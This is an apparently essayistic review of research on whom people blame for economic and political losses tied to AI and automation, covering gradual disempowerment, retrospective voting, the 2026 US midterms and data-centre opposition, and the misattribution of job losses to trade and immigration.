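# Who Would Be Blamed if AI Reduced People's Control over Their Lives

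## What counts as blaming the wrong cause

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the work and makes some of the decisions once left to people. If this continues slowly, many people could lose income, standing or a say in their own affairs without clearly seeing why. They would still be angry and look for something to blame. To blame is to hold someone or something responsible for a harm, whether or not they caused it. Research on elections, prejudice and automation shows that people sometimes blame governments, immigrants or foreign competitors for losses those groups did not cause. Whether the same would happen with AI depends partly on what counts as blaming the wrong cause, which is harder to decide than it may seem.

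### A redundancy at an Australian bank

Kathryn Sullivan worked for the Commonwealth Bank of Australia for 25 years. She spent the last few writing scripts and procedures for the bank's new messaging system. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA’s AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she recalls being excited about the chatbot she was helping to build, which she thought would take over her menial tasks. She expected the bank to find her another job when that work ended, according to AAP's *Bank admits mistake over worker who lost job to AI*. Instead, the bank made her and 44 colleagues redundant in July 2025.

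Accounts differ on why Sullivan lost her job. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* reports that the bank said an AI "voice bot" would replace the 45 roles and claimed that AI had cut calls by about 2,000 a week, a figure her union disputed. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* gives the union's account, in which calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. Offshoring, which means moving work to employees or suppliers in another country, was another possible cause. Earlier that year it had emerged that the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India, months after dismissing hundreds of Australian staff. NDTV's *Australian bank fires employee after 25 years, replaces her with AI* quotes Sullivan as saying that she and her colleagues "knew that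 messaging would eventually be sent offshore".

The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, blamed the bank throughout, but her account of why it cut the jobs changed. When the bank announced the cuts, HR Leader reported that she accused it of cutting jobs because of AI while also offshoring work to India. After the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, she told Information Age that AI had been "a cover" for saving money.

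Sullivan did not need to settle the matter either, because she knew who had made the decision and could confront them in person. SBS's *Kathryn lost her banking job to a chatbot* reports that the bank offered the 45 workers a chance to stay after the union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Michael West Media's *Worker who lost job to chatbot confronts bank bosses* (2025) reports that in October she went to the bank's annual general meeting in Brisbane, complained that some of the jobs on offer were not the ones people had lost, and asked the executives what they now had in place to protect current staff. The chairman said, "We made a mistake."

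### Gradual disempowerment

Many losses of control would be much harder to trace. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any sudden takeover. They start from the observation that states and markets have served people partly because they needed people. A firm that needs workers must pay them enough to keep them, and their wages make them customers whom other firms have to satisfy. A government that relies on taxes on wages, and needs people as soldiers and officials, has a reason beyond winning elections to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

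Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control over institutions. People also have influence because institutions need their work, though nobody had to design it. AI that can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers would remove that need, and with it much of the reason for institutions to look after them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each firm or ministry that replaces people with AI may be acting sensibly in its own interest, and those that don't may fall behind their rivals.

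Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, but they may still live well, even better than before. Suppose, for example, that an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them, while the rest go to AI-run firms that answer to nobody in particular. If output grows to 1,000 units and the human share falls to 10 per cent, people receive 100 units. They are two-thirds richer, but their share is a sixth of what it was. Under absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people lose the means to protect their own basic interests, whatever happens to total output. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that people in this position are compared to cattle on an industrial farm.

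Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice that they were losing control over their lives and whether they could coordinate to stop it, but their argument includes no theory of whom people would hold responsible. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios treat the public too much as an onlooker. In his view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise around that interpretation and so change the course of events. He adds in a footnote that, when companies lay people off, the true cause matters less than who the public comes to see as responsible.

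That is surely right in the short run, since people act on what they believe. But the true cause still matters, because a town that blames imports for job losses caused by software may get a tariff and still keep losing jobs.

### Three judgements inside one word

Blame involves judging that something is wrong, what caused it, and who should answer for it. People can get stuck on any of these judgements or get it wrong.

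The classic treatment is *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, a work in the sociology of law by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981). They wanted to know why so few injuries reach a court, and they divided the process of getting there into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognizing that an experience has been injurious. Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years on the job, and the disease became a ground for compensation only when they stopped doing so. Blaming is when the worker holds his employer, or the manufacturer of the insulation, at fault. Claiming is asking that party for a remedy.

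In Felstiner and colleagues' scheme, most injuries drop out early, before anyone has complained to the party at fault. They also distinguish a grievance from a complaint against no one in particular, such as one about the weather or perhaps inflation. With AI, someone whose income rises while she loses influence may never name the loss as a harm, and someone who does may see it as the result of technological change and blame no one. People also move back and forth between the stages on the way to a legal dispute, according to Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, which draws on 572 articles that apply or cite the scheme.

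*Social Psychology and the Emergence of Disputes*, an article that builds on the same scheme, treats the middle stage, blaming, as coming to see someone as both responsible for the injury and obliged to remedy it. A person can make one of these judgements without the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* makes a related distinction between retrospective responsibility, which concerns what a person has done, and prospective responsibility, which concerns the duties she has from now on.

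A responsibility to remedy is a duty to repair or prevent a harm, and it can fall on someone who did not cause it. The political philosopher David Miller developed the idea for relations between nations. Brooks explains in a critical article that, on Miller's theory, a nation may have to help another in need even if it bears no causal or moral responsibility for that need. Dzah, in a thesis at Central European University, lists the six connections that Miller thinks can create such a duty: having caused the harm, being morally at fault for it, being responsible for the outcome, having the capacity to help, belonging to the same community, and having benefited. If software displaces workers, their government may therefore have a duty to help them even if it never bought any software, because it has the capacity to help and they are its citizens. A resident can demand that help without being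 mistaken about what caused the job losses.

Two other responses do target something other than the cause of a harm, and they can look identical in an opinion poll. Misattribution is a mistaken belief about the cause, which leads people to blame the wrong target. Substitution is knowing the cause but demanding action against a different target. Suppose two neighbours both want tariffs after the local plant cuts jobs. One believes imports caused the cuts. The other knows robots did, but doesn't want to restrict an industry in which her country leads the world. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that many American voters resemble the second neighbour. Economic nationalists, who value their country's self-sufficiency, are wary of regulating automation because the United States has a comparative advantage in making the technology, and they are more comfortable restricting imports.

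Better information could change the first neighbour's mind but not the second's. *Automation, immigration and fear* (Axios, 2019) reports that when the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people about automation's threat to jobs, their views on immigration and trade did not change. This result is consistent with substitution, but also with people not believing her.

### A town that loses 100 jobs

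An example with invented numbers shows how misattribution could be measured. A town loses 100 jobs in a year: 60 to software, 25 to weak demand for what the town makes, 10 to imports and 5 to other causes, none of them connected with immigration. A pollster then asks residents what caused the losses and calculates the share of blame they place on each cause.

| Cause | Jobs lost | Share of blame (%) | Difference |
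|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 | 20 | −40 |
| Weak demand | 25 | 15 | −10 |
| Imports | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Immigrants | 0 | 20 | +20 |
| Other causes | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Imports and immigrants together get 50 points more blame than they deserve, and software and weak demand get 50 points less. By this measure, half of the town's blame is misplaced. Some of it is scapegoating, which means blaming a person or group for a harm they did not cause or caused only in small part.

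The column of jobs lost is the weak spot, because causes interact. Suppose software replaced 60 people, but the employer bought the software that replaced 20 of them only because the slump forced it to save money, and would otherwise have kept them. Without the software, 60 jobs would have survived. Without the slump, 45 would have survived, made up of the 25 already attributed to it and those 20. Removing the imports would have saved 10 jobs, and removing the other causes would have saved 5. These figures add up to 120, although the town lost only 100 jobs, because removing either the software or the slump would have saved the same 20 jobs, so they are counted twice.

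One could split the 20 evenly, which attributes 50 of the lost jobs to software and 35 to weak demand. The blame on imports and immigrants is still 50 points too high. But suppose demand was weak because foreign rivals had taken the town's customers. Then foreign competition caused 35 of the losses, and the residents who put 40 per cent of the blame on imports were nearly right. Blaming immigrants is still a mistake, because they caused no job losses in any of these cases.

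Real layoffs mix their causes in this way. Hindustan Times' *Employee laid off from Amazon after 10 years* reproduces a post by a worker whom Amazon laid off in January 2026. She said the company had moved her job to India to help pay for a $200 billion investment in data centres and AI. If she is right, it is unclear whether to count her job as lost to offshoring or to AI. AP's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* describes some companies that cut jobs they consider redundant because of AI, and others that cut jobs to free up money for AI, where no machine has taken over the work.

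The table also lacks a row for the employer, which better data would not fix. Management chose to install the software behind the 60 job losses in the first row, possibly under pressure from competitors. The company is a cause of the losses and also the party that decided on them. A resident who blames the company is naming another cause of the same losses, much as the shipyard worker could hold either his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible. The former Amazon worker did the same when she mentioned India and AI, and then described layoffs in her industry as financial decisions that executives had made.

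A finding that people blame their employer or government does not by itself show that they are mistaken. To judge that, we would need to know what they think the employer or government did, and whether they mean that it caused the problem or that it should fix it. Few surveys include questions on all of this.

### Who could take the blame

Politicians are an obvious target, since they write the rules and voters can remove them. So are foreigners, minorities, and the companies that install or sell AI. People may also blame the AI systems themselves, although a chatbot can't apologise or pay compensation. In Quartz's *The age of AI layoffs is already here*, the behavioural scientist Sekoul Krastev suggests that being replaced by another person feels like rejection by one employer, while being replaced by AI can cause a wider, less personal disgust. That kind of disgust isn't clearly directed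 at anyone in particular.

People may also blame themselves. Simplice Fosso ran security operations at a large consulting firm and watched for months as his employer tested a machine-learning system that sorted threats as accurately as his team did. He told Quartz that he had swung between relief and "self-doubt" in the months before the layoff, and that he had kept his bruised ego private. People who blame themselves don't demand anything of a company or a government, so their anger puts no pressure on either.

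Researchers disagree about which of these targets would draw most of the anger. Some expect voters to blame whoever held office when things got worse, as they have after other misfortunes. Others expect foreigners and minorities to be blamed, because they are familiar targets and politicians know how to direct anger at them. A third group thinks people would recognize AI's role and blame it and the companies that make it. A fourth argues that blaming governments and companies isn't a mistake, since they choose how AI enters people's lives and can repair the damage.

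## The view that voters would punish whoever is in office

A person can vote against the government without knowing why her life has got worse. Political scientists call it retrospective voting when people vote for or against those in office based on how things have gone under them. To vote against them this way, a voter only needs to notice that she is worse off and know which politician or party is in office.

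Suppose software slowly takes over office work in a country and pay stops rising. Hardly anyone can say how much of the damage comes from software, so voters remove the government, as they have in other bad times. Firms keep buying the software under the next government, pay stays flat, and four years later voters remove that government too. AI keeps spreading through each change of government because no party has had to take a position on it.

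The strongest version of this view is that voters would punish incumbents for things no government could have prevented, and that the punishment would not extend to AI. Researchers have argued for decades about whether voters punish incumbents for bad luck, but they had almost no evidence about AI until the American elections of November 2026.

### Sharks and football

In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey in less than two weeks. Holidaymakers stayed away at the height of the season, and the resort towns lost income they depended on. President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels compared his vote in New Jersey's counties with his vote in 1912 in *Blind Retrospection*, a 2004 working paper. They estimated that he did about three percentage points worse in the beach counties than his earlier results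 there would predict. Within one of those counties, Ocean, they found a similar gap between beach and inland towns. Wilson could not have stopped the sharks, so they concluded that voters in pain will punish whoever is in power.

Fowler and Hall re-examined this evidence in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*. They collected every fatal shark attack in US history and county returns from every presidential election between 1872 and 2012, and found no systematic evidence that attacks affect elections. When they reworked the New Jersey figures, the county result became smaller and statistically weaker under other ways of setting up the comparison. The town result in Ocean County shrank once they corrected errors in it, and the other beach counties showed nothing similar. They also ran placebo tests, applying the same method to places where no shark had attacked anyone, and found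 gaps like the one in New Jersey. New Jersey has only 21 counties, and the four on the ocean have a good deal in common, so they can swing together for reasons unrelated to sharks.

Achen and Bartels (2018) stood by their New Jersey result in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*. They accused Fowler and Hall of ignoring the politics and history of the period and of running many tests meant to cast "all-purpose doubt" on the finding. They said this approach had led their critics into historical misjudgements and statistical lapses.

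Achen and Bartels have a point about the national data. One death on a quiet beach does not ruin a region's summer trade, so a search through every attack in US history could easily miss an effect that depends on lost income. But that doesn't resolve the problems Fowler and Hall found in the New Jersey data, so the shark study is too fragile to support a prediction about AI.

In their 2004 paper, Achen and Bartels also looked at the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, and found no sign that voters had punished anyone for it. They argued that people punish the government for their suffering only when they have a story, persuasive to those around them, that connects the government to the harm or to the failure to relieve it. In 1918 nobody had told such a story about the flu. If they are right, losses caused by AI would hurt incumbents only if somebody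 first persuaded voters that the government had let the losses happen or done too little afterwards.

College football is an even purer test of whether irrelevant events affect votes, since politicians aren't responsible for the score. Healy, Malhotra and Mo reported in 2010 that a win by the local team in the ten days before a presidential, Senate or governor's election raised the incumbent party's vote share in the team's home county by 1.61 percentage points. Strong teams might come from places that favor incumbents, so they also used betting odds to identify unexpected wins.

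Fowler and Hall cite a 2015 reanalysis of the football data by Fowler and Montagnes, which concluded that the result is most likely a false positive, a pattern produced by chance. If cheerful fans reward incumbents, the effect should be strongest where people care most about football. It should also help both a Democratic governor and a Republican senator when both parties are defending seats in the same county on the same day. Fowler and Montagnes found neither pattern, and they found no effect of professional games, which have a bigger following.

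Graham, Huber, Malhotra and Mo later ran preregistered replications, committing to a method before they looked at the results. The two camps disagreed about what the results meant. Even if the effect is real, it has little to do with blame. A fan whose team has just lost may be in a bad mood and rate the governor lower because of it, but she does not blame him for the defeat.

### Bad weather and disaster relief

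Evidence on weather is harder to dismiss, partly because droughts and floods do much more damage. Achen and Bartels compared presidential election results across the US states over the twentieth century with how dry or wet each state had been. The president's party did worse in states with too little or too much rain. They estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore, the sitting vice-president, in 2000 because of that year's weather. That is under 3 per cent of the about 105 million votes cast, but the election was close enough for far fewer votes to decide it.

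Cole, Healy and Werker combined data on rainfall, public relief and elections in India and found that voters there also punish the ruling party for weather it cannot control, but that fewer do so when the party responds vigorously. Blattman, a development economist who discusses the study on his blog, does not think this is silly. Voters have trouble telling bad luck from bad government, so they reward politicians in good times and punish them in bad ones. In some formal models, this habit is reasonable for similar reasons, though Blattman finds it harder to defend voters who punish politicians for shark attacks.

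American studies disagree about how voters respond to disasters. Heersink, Jenkins and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Disasters, ‘Partisan Retrospection,’ and U.S. Presidential Elections*, divide them into those that find voters punish officials indiscriminately and those that find voters take the relief effort into account. They add that party loyalty also affects how voters respond, which they call partisan retrospection. A president may therefore lose votes after a flood in one county but not in another that suffered the same damage.

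Even voters who judge a government by its disaster relief can judge it badly. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county election returns with federal spending on disaster relief and preparation. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparation, even though the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

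The same thing could easily happen with AI. A clerk who loses her job to software and receives a government payment knows that the government helped her, but a clerk who keeps her job because of a rule that a ministry wrote five years earlier doesn't know that the rule protected her. Politicians who want to be re-elected would then have good reason to compensate people after the damage and little reason to prevent it. Incumbents could survive by paying generous relief while AI went on replacing people, which is a different prediction from governments falling one after another.

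The comparison with a flood is limited because a flood arrives on a particular day and everyone in the area knows about it. If AI reduces people's pay or influence over ten years, there may be no moment when a government can visibly help.

### Oil prices and state governors

AI is more likely to affect voters through the economy than as a flood would, so the closest parallels are economic shocks that officeholders did not cause. In *Are Voters Rational*, Wolfers (2002) tested whether American voters can separate a governor's performance from luck. He reasoned that sensible voters should ignore good or bad results that the governor did not cause, because otherwise they will keep bad governors who are lucky and dismiss good ones who are unlucky.

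He found that voters compare their state's economy with the national one, so a governor does not take all the blame for a national recession. But voters in oil-producing states tend to re-elect governors when the oil price rises and remove them when it falls, although governors do not set the price.

Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 6 per cent across the country, but from 4 to 9 per cent in a state with many call centres and insurance offices, because AI software is replacing their staff. A voter who holds the governor responsible for everything blames him for all 5 points. A second voter compares the state with the rest of the country, subtracts the 2-point national rise, and blames him for 3. A third knows how many of the state's jobs software can do, would have expected 9 per cent under any governor, and doesn't blame him at all. Wolfers's voters resemble the second voter, who adjusts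 only for the national rise.

If people vote this way, the political damage from AI would depend on where the losses fell. Losses spread evenly across the country would hurt the president more than the governors, while losses concentrated in a few states would hurt the governors of those states because of the mix of jobs they happened to inherit. On the day of the 2002 elections, when 36 of the 50 states were choosing governors, Leigh and Wolfers (2002) warned in *Oil prices may make US voters swing* that it was "not an ideal time to be running a state". Up to a third of the major parties' governorships looked likely to change hands.

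Other research suggests that voters consider how much control an incumbent has. Ebeid and Rodden, in *Economic Geography and Economic Voting*, argue that growth and unemployment are poor signs of a governor's competence in states that depend on farming and natural resources, because the weather and world prices move these figures. They found that the economy mattered less to governors' elections in those states than elsewhere, as we would expect if voters understood this.

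The two results can both be true, because voters in an oil state may discount the state's economy only partly. Suppose they give a governor half as much credit for growth as voters elsewhere would. The link between growth and votes would then be weaker than in other states, as Ebeid and Rodden found, but a jump in the oil price would still help the governor, as Wolfers found.

The pattern also holds for national leaders. Campello and Zucco (2016) studied presidents in Latin America, where many economies depend on foreign borrowing and on exports of commodities such as copper, soya or oil. They built a measure from world commodity prices and US interest rates, neither of which a Latin American president controls. In countries that export commodities and save little, this measure helped predict how popular presidents were and whether they or their parties kept power. A president who took office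 at the start of a commodity boom could seem competent, while an equally able one could fail a few years later.

This is the best evidence for the view because it doesn't depend on a handful of counties, as the shark study does, and because the shock affects voters through their incomes, as AI's effects on employment would. The situation is also similar to that of a country that buys its AI from abroad and has little say over how fast it improves.

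### Whether a government could plead AI

Governments do sometimes avoid blame by pointing to outside forces. Hellwig and Samuels (2007) studied elections in 75 countries and found that voters are less inclined to reward governments for growth or punish them for a slump where trade and foreign investment play a larger part in the economy. Hellwig's survey research suggests that this is because people who think world markets leave their government little room to act give the economy less weight when they vote.

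A prime minister in office during heavy job losses might say that AI caused them and that every other country is suffering too. In a small country this would be partly true. The governments of Portugal and New Zealand don't decide what laboratories in California release, and if they banned the use of those laboratories' products, the work might move to other countries.

Voters would find the excuse harder to accept from a government that had encouraged AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. President Trump said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should go without a data centre, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Politicians who claim credit for bringing in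 a technology can hardly claim later that its effects were beyond their control. Even voters who accept that a government did not cause their losses may expect it to help, as they do after a failed monsoon.

The view has a further difficulty, which seems to me the more serious one for anyone who expects AI to escape notice. To use AI as an excuse, a government has to tell people that AI caused their losses. If people believe this, they may blame AI instead of the government. But the excuse won't work on people who have never connected their losses with AI, and they will punish the government. An incumbent in trouble therefore has a motive to make AI more visible, and so does the opposition whenever the government has been friendly to the industry.

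### The midterm elections of November 2026

In November 2026 the Republicans, who held the presidency, lost control of Congress. CBS News (2026) reported from its exit polls that the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 hurt his party two years later. Voters had punished first a Democratic government and then a Republican one over the economy, as a believer in retrospective voting would expect. On election night CBS News described the vote as a referendum on the president, with the cost of living well ahead of other concerns. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, found Democratic voters united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most.

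AI became a campaign issue mainly because of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from the Republicans had all campaigned against data centres. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) adds that pro-AI campaign groups spent heavily but had trouble turning the money into victories.

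It is harder to establish whether data centres changed how people voted. In an NBC exit poll that Nazzaro and Frazin cite, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. About two-thirds of these voters were Democrats and a third were Republicans, according to the political scientist Trish in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*. Trish warns that exit polls need careful reading. People who say that an issue was a major factor might have voted the same way without it.

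The same NBC poll found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community. Opposition that broad must include many Republican voters, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) confirms that it does. Most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, but most Republicans were also opponents, and they still voted largely for their own party. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground races. That figure comes from a poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, and it does not show that the issue won Democrats votes.

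The most careful figures come from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, which the researchers described in Talking Points Memo. Sixty-five per cent of respondents opposed data centres in their community, including 52 per cent of Republicans. Among opponents, 48 per cent intended to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25 per cent for the Republican. Democrats' greater dislike of data centres could explain much of that gap, but opponents were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

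This is a link between an attitude connected with AI and the intention to vote against the party in power, measured three months before anyone voted. Voting intentions could also have influenced the attitude. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, and people who already meant to vote for them may have adopted their position.

Most people in the survey did not mention AI taking their jobs or making decisions for them. Asked for reasons in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the price of water or power. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its industry. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for voters' fear of being replaced by AI. That may be true of some voters, but the figures connect votes with data centres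 and do not show that the Republicans lost votes because people worried about losing work or control to AI.

They also fit badly with the idea that voters blindly punish whoever is in office. In Ohio the Democrat Sherrod Brown attacked Senator Jon Husted for his past support of data centres, and in Texas Gina Hinojosa attacked Abbott's record of backing tax breaks for them. Both complaints were about things the incumbents had done. Abbott lost even though he had announced during the year that Texas would stop issuing new permits, a pause that Hinojosa told voters was one "in name only".

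Most importantly, voters acted against the AI industry itself. Trish counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and all but one ended in restrictions. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people, where a project was already under way and local leaders argued that restrictions would cost the town revenue. The total somewhat overstates how widely the opposition spread. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements.

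Even so, people who could vote directly on a piece of the AI industry did so on the same day as they voted against the president's party. They could because a data centre has a site, a developer and a planning application. Nazzaro and Frazin call data centres one of the only tangible representations of AI development. A town has no comparable way to vote on software that sifts job applications or decides who gets a loan, so someone who suspects that such software has harmed her may only be able to vote against the government.

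## The view that foreigners and minorities would take the blame

Many researchers expect anger about automation to increase support for parties that promise to cut immigration or tax imports. People who have no vote on the software that took over their work can usually vote for such a party. In these researchers' view, people who feel their pay or standing slipping look for someone who has gained at their expense, and they blame an out-group, meaning people they regard as not belonging to their own nation, ethnicity or community.

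People who had done nothing to cause the losses would then suffer for them, and AI would carry on as before.

### Why foreigners make easier targets than machines

The political scientist Nicole Wu makes the fullest case for this view in *Misattributed Blame* (2022). She argues that American workers at risk from automation turn against trade and immigration because they mistake the source of their insecurity. Three conditions make this mistake likely.

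Politicians gain from blaming out-groups. A candidate who warns about foreign workers can make voters anxious, and anxious people are more likely to vote. The candidate can also promise an easy-to-picture remedy, such as a border wall or a tariff, but would find it much harder to persuade people that a more efficient machine is bad and that the government should hold it back. In 2016, Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate to acknowledge the challenge of automation, and her campaign website mentioned it just six times.

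Foreign competition is also easier to see than automation. When a company moves a plant abroad, the plant closes on a particular day and reporters cover it. A company that automates can cut jobs gradually by not replacing people who retire. Wu cites Guisinger, who studied more than 40 years of news about trade and found that bad news produced almost 40 per cent more stories than good news.

The last condition is that people like technology. Few would give up cash machines to bring back bank tellers, and only 6.9 per cent of Americans in the 2011 World Values Survey thought more emphasis on technology would be bad. People also underestimate the threat to themselves. In a 2016 Pew survey, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work people do today within 50 years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist.

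Hardly anyone saw automation as a national problem at the time. In 2016 the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of voters, asked people to name the country's most important problem, and three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Ten years later, candidates for governor were campaigning against data centres. Wu's account therefore better describes a public that has not yet noticed the technology than one that has.

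### Automation risk and attitudes in 2016

Wu tested her argument with the same survey. She used respondents' own descriptions of their work to match 2,652 of them to official occupation codes. She then assigned each person the automation risk of their occupation, an estimate of how likely machines or software are to take over its tasks.

The estimates came from Frey and Osborne. They worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to judge whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and used it to score hundreds of other occupations from 0 (safe) to 1 (fully automatable). A fashion designer scores much lower than a court clerk, because design takes creativity.

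Wu compared these scores with people's views on immigration, free trade agreements and companies that hire workers abroad. She controlled for education, income, party, nationalism, the threat that imports and offshoring posed to people's jobs, and ethnocentrism, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own ethnic group than towards others. That left about 1,800 people in the full analysis. She repeated it with about 1,120 people in non-tradable work, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers, who face almost no competition from imports.

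| View | Link with automation risk, all workers | Link, non-tradable work only |
|---|---|---|
| Wants less immigration | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Opposes free trade agreements | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Wants the government to discourage hiring abroad | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.55 |

The figures are differences in log odds between the safest occupation and the riskiest. A value of 0.46 means the odds of wanting less immigration are about 1.6 times as high in the riskiest occupation. If 40 per cent of people in the safest jobs wanted less immigration, about 51 per cent of otherwise similar people in the riskiest jobs would too.

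That is a real difference, but party mattered more. Each step towards the Republicans on the survey's party scale added 0.30 to the immigration figure, so a step and a half made as much difference as moving from the safest job to the riskiest. The result on offshoring among all workers may be weak because people disagreed so little about it. Seventy per cent already wanted the government to discourage companies from hiring abroad, and only 4 per cent wanted it to encourage them.

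The study's most useful results are those for workers in non-tradable jobs, such as teachers. These workers have little to fear from imports and gain from cheaper goods, so it is hard to explain their opposition to trade as self-interest. This reasoning works less well for immigration, because immigrants can compete for non-tradable jobs such as waiting tables.

Wu infers blame from policy views, because the questions she used did not ask what people thought had caused job losses. The data are also correlational. People in routine jobs may differ from others in ways her controls miss, such as the news they watch, and those differences could explain their views on trade and immigration.

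Other researchers dispute the risk scores themselves. Frey and Osborne put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at how tasks differ among people with the same job title, and put the figure at 9 per cent. The scores also predate today's AI, which can produce a passable dress design in seconds, so the workers with high scores may not be the ones AI threatens most.

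In Wu's data, people still in the labour force whose occupations had already automated heavily were friendlier to trade and no more hostile to immigration. She suggests that these workers had survived automation and perhaps gained from it, because it made their employers more competitive. Among nearly 1,000 people who were unemployed or had left the labour force, past automation was associated with more opposition to both trade and immigration. This fits her explanation, but the survey does not show when these people lost their work or whether automation contributed.

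Workers who put most of the blame for job losses on imports exaggerate a real cause. Acemoglu and colleagues (2016) estimated that Chinese competition accounted for about 10 per cent of the manufacturing jobs the United States lost in the 2000s, or nearly 20 per cent counting indirect effects. The case for blaming immigrants is weaker. Wu cites Card's study of the Cubans who arrived suddenly in Miami in 1980, which found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of low-skilled workers, although other economists have since challenged the study.

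### Studies that ask about the cause

Mutz (2021), in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, comes closer to measuring blame. She found that as of 2018 public discussion in America attributed the loss of manufacturing jobs mainly to trade. She also ran two survey experiments that randomly varied whether respondents saw information attributing job losses to trade or to automation, to test how this affected their answers.

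The explanation people received for job losses affected their support for international trade, how bad they felt about the losses, and whether they thought tariffs could bring manufacturing jobs back. When white Americans attributed even a single lost job to trade, they expressed a stronger sense of national superiority. So the belief that foreigners took a job can have political effects whether or not it is true. Zhang's studies, which Axios reported, suggest that correcting the belief may not remove those effects.

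In *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025) tested whether the cause of layoffs affects what kind of leader people want. They surveyed about 3,500 Americans in December 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Each person imagined that a local company was laying off 1,000 employees. Some read that the company was moving production abroad, others that it was replacing the workers with new technology, and the rest that it was going bankrupt.

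People were more likely to think politicians should prevent layoffs caused by offshoring (by 14 percentage points) or automation (by 9 points) than layoffs caused by bankruptcy. Offshoring, but not automation, also made people about 5 per cent more favourable to leaders with authoritarian traits, such as a willingness to ignore rules or use force.

One explanation Baccini and colleagues offer is that offshoring benefits an identifiable out-group, foreign workers, while automation does not. This supports Wu's claim that foreigners make better political targets than machines, but it also suggests a limit to her argument. People who were plainly informed that technology had eliminated the jobs did not turn to authoritarian leaders, so automation may lead people to support such leaders only when they believe foreigners are responsible.

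### Worry about migration in six countries

Europeans show a pattern like the one Wu found, although this evidence also concerns attitudes, not blame. *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) used a 2020 survey of working people in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how worried they were about technological change, economic globalization and migration.

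Buzzelli found that people in more routine occupations worried more about migration, as did people in regions where factories had adopted many robots. In his main analysis, he found no significant link between routine work and worry about technology, even though technology threatens routine jobs most.

The effects are small. A worker whose job was one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) more routine than average scored about 0.18 points higher on worry about migration, while people on the far right scored 3.6 points higher than those on the left. With more than 16,000 respondents, even a slight difference can be statistically reliable.

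The question also covered people's worries for themselves "and/or" their country. A clerk might give migration a nine because she worries about housing or crime, without thinking migrants have affected her job. Buzzelli calls the result misattribution, but the answers don't distinguish this clerk from one who thinks migrants are driving down her pay.

He tested one rival explanation. Automation may push people out of middling jobs and into competition with migrants for low-paid work, which would make their worry reasonable. The link should then be strongest among people with low incomes or little education, but it was not. Routine work had almost the same effect on people with low incomes (0.16 points) as on everyone else (0.17 points). The low-income estimate is less certain because that group was much smaller, but nothing in the figures suggests that competition for low-paid jobs explains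 the whole pattern.

Buzzelli thinks loss of status explains it better. Relatively few routine workers lose their jobs outright. Instead, their occupations shrink as older colleagues retire, promotions go to people whose skills complement the new technology, and jobs that once carried some prestige become dead ends. People whose standing is falling may become hostile to groups they regard as lower still. He had no measure of status, so he could not test this directly. If he is right, AI could produce hostility to migrants even where it caused little unemployment.

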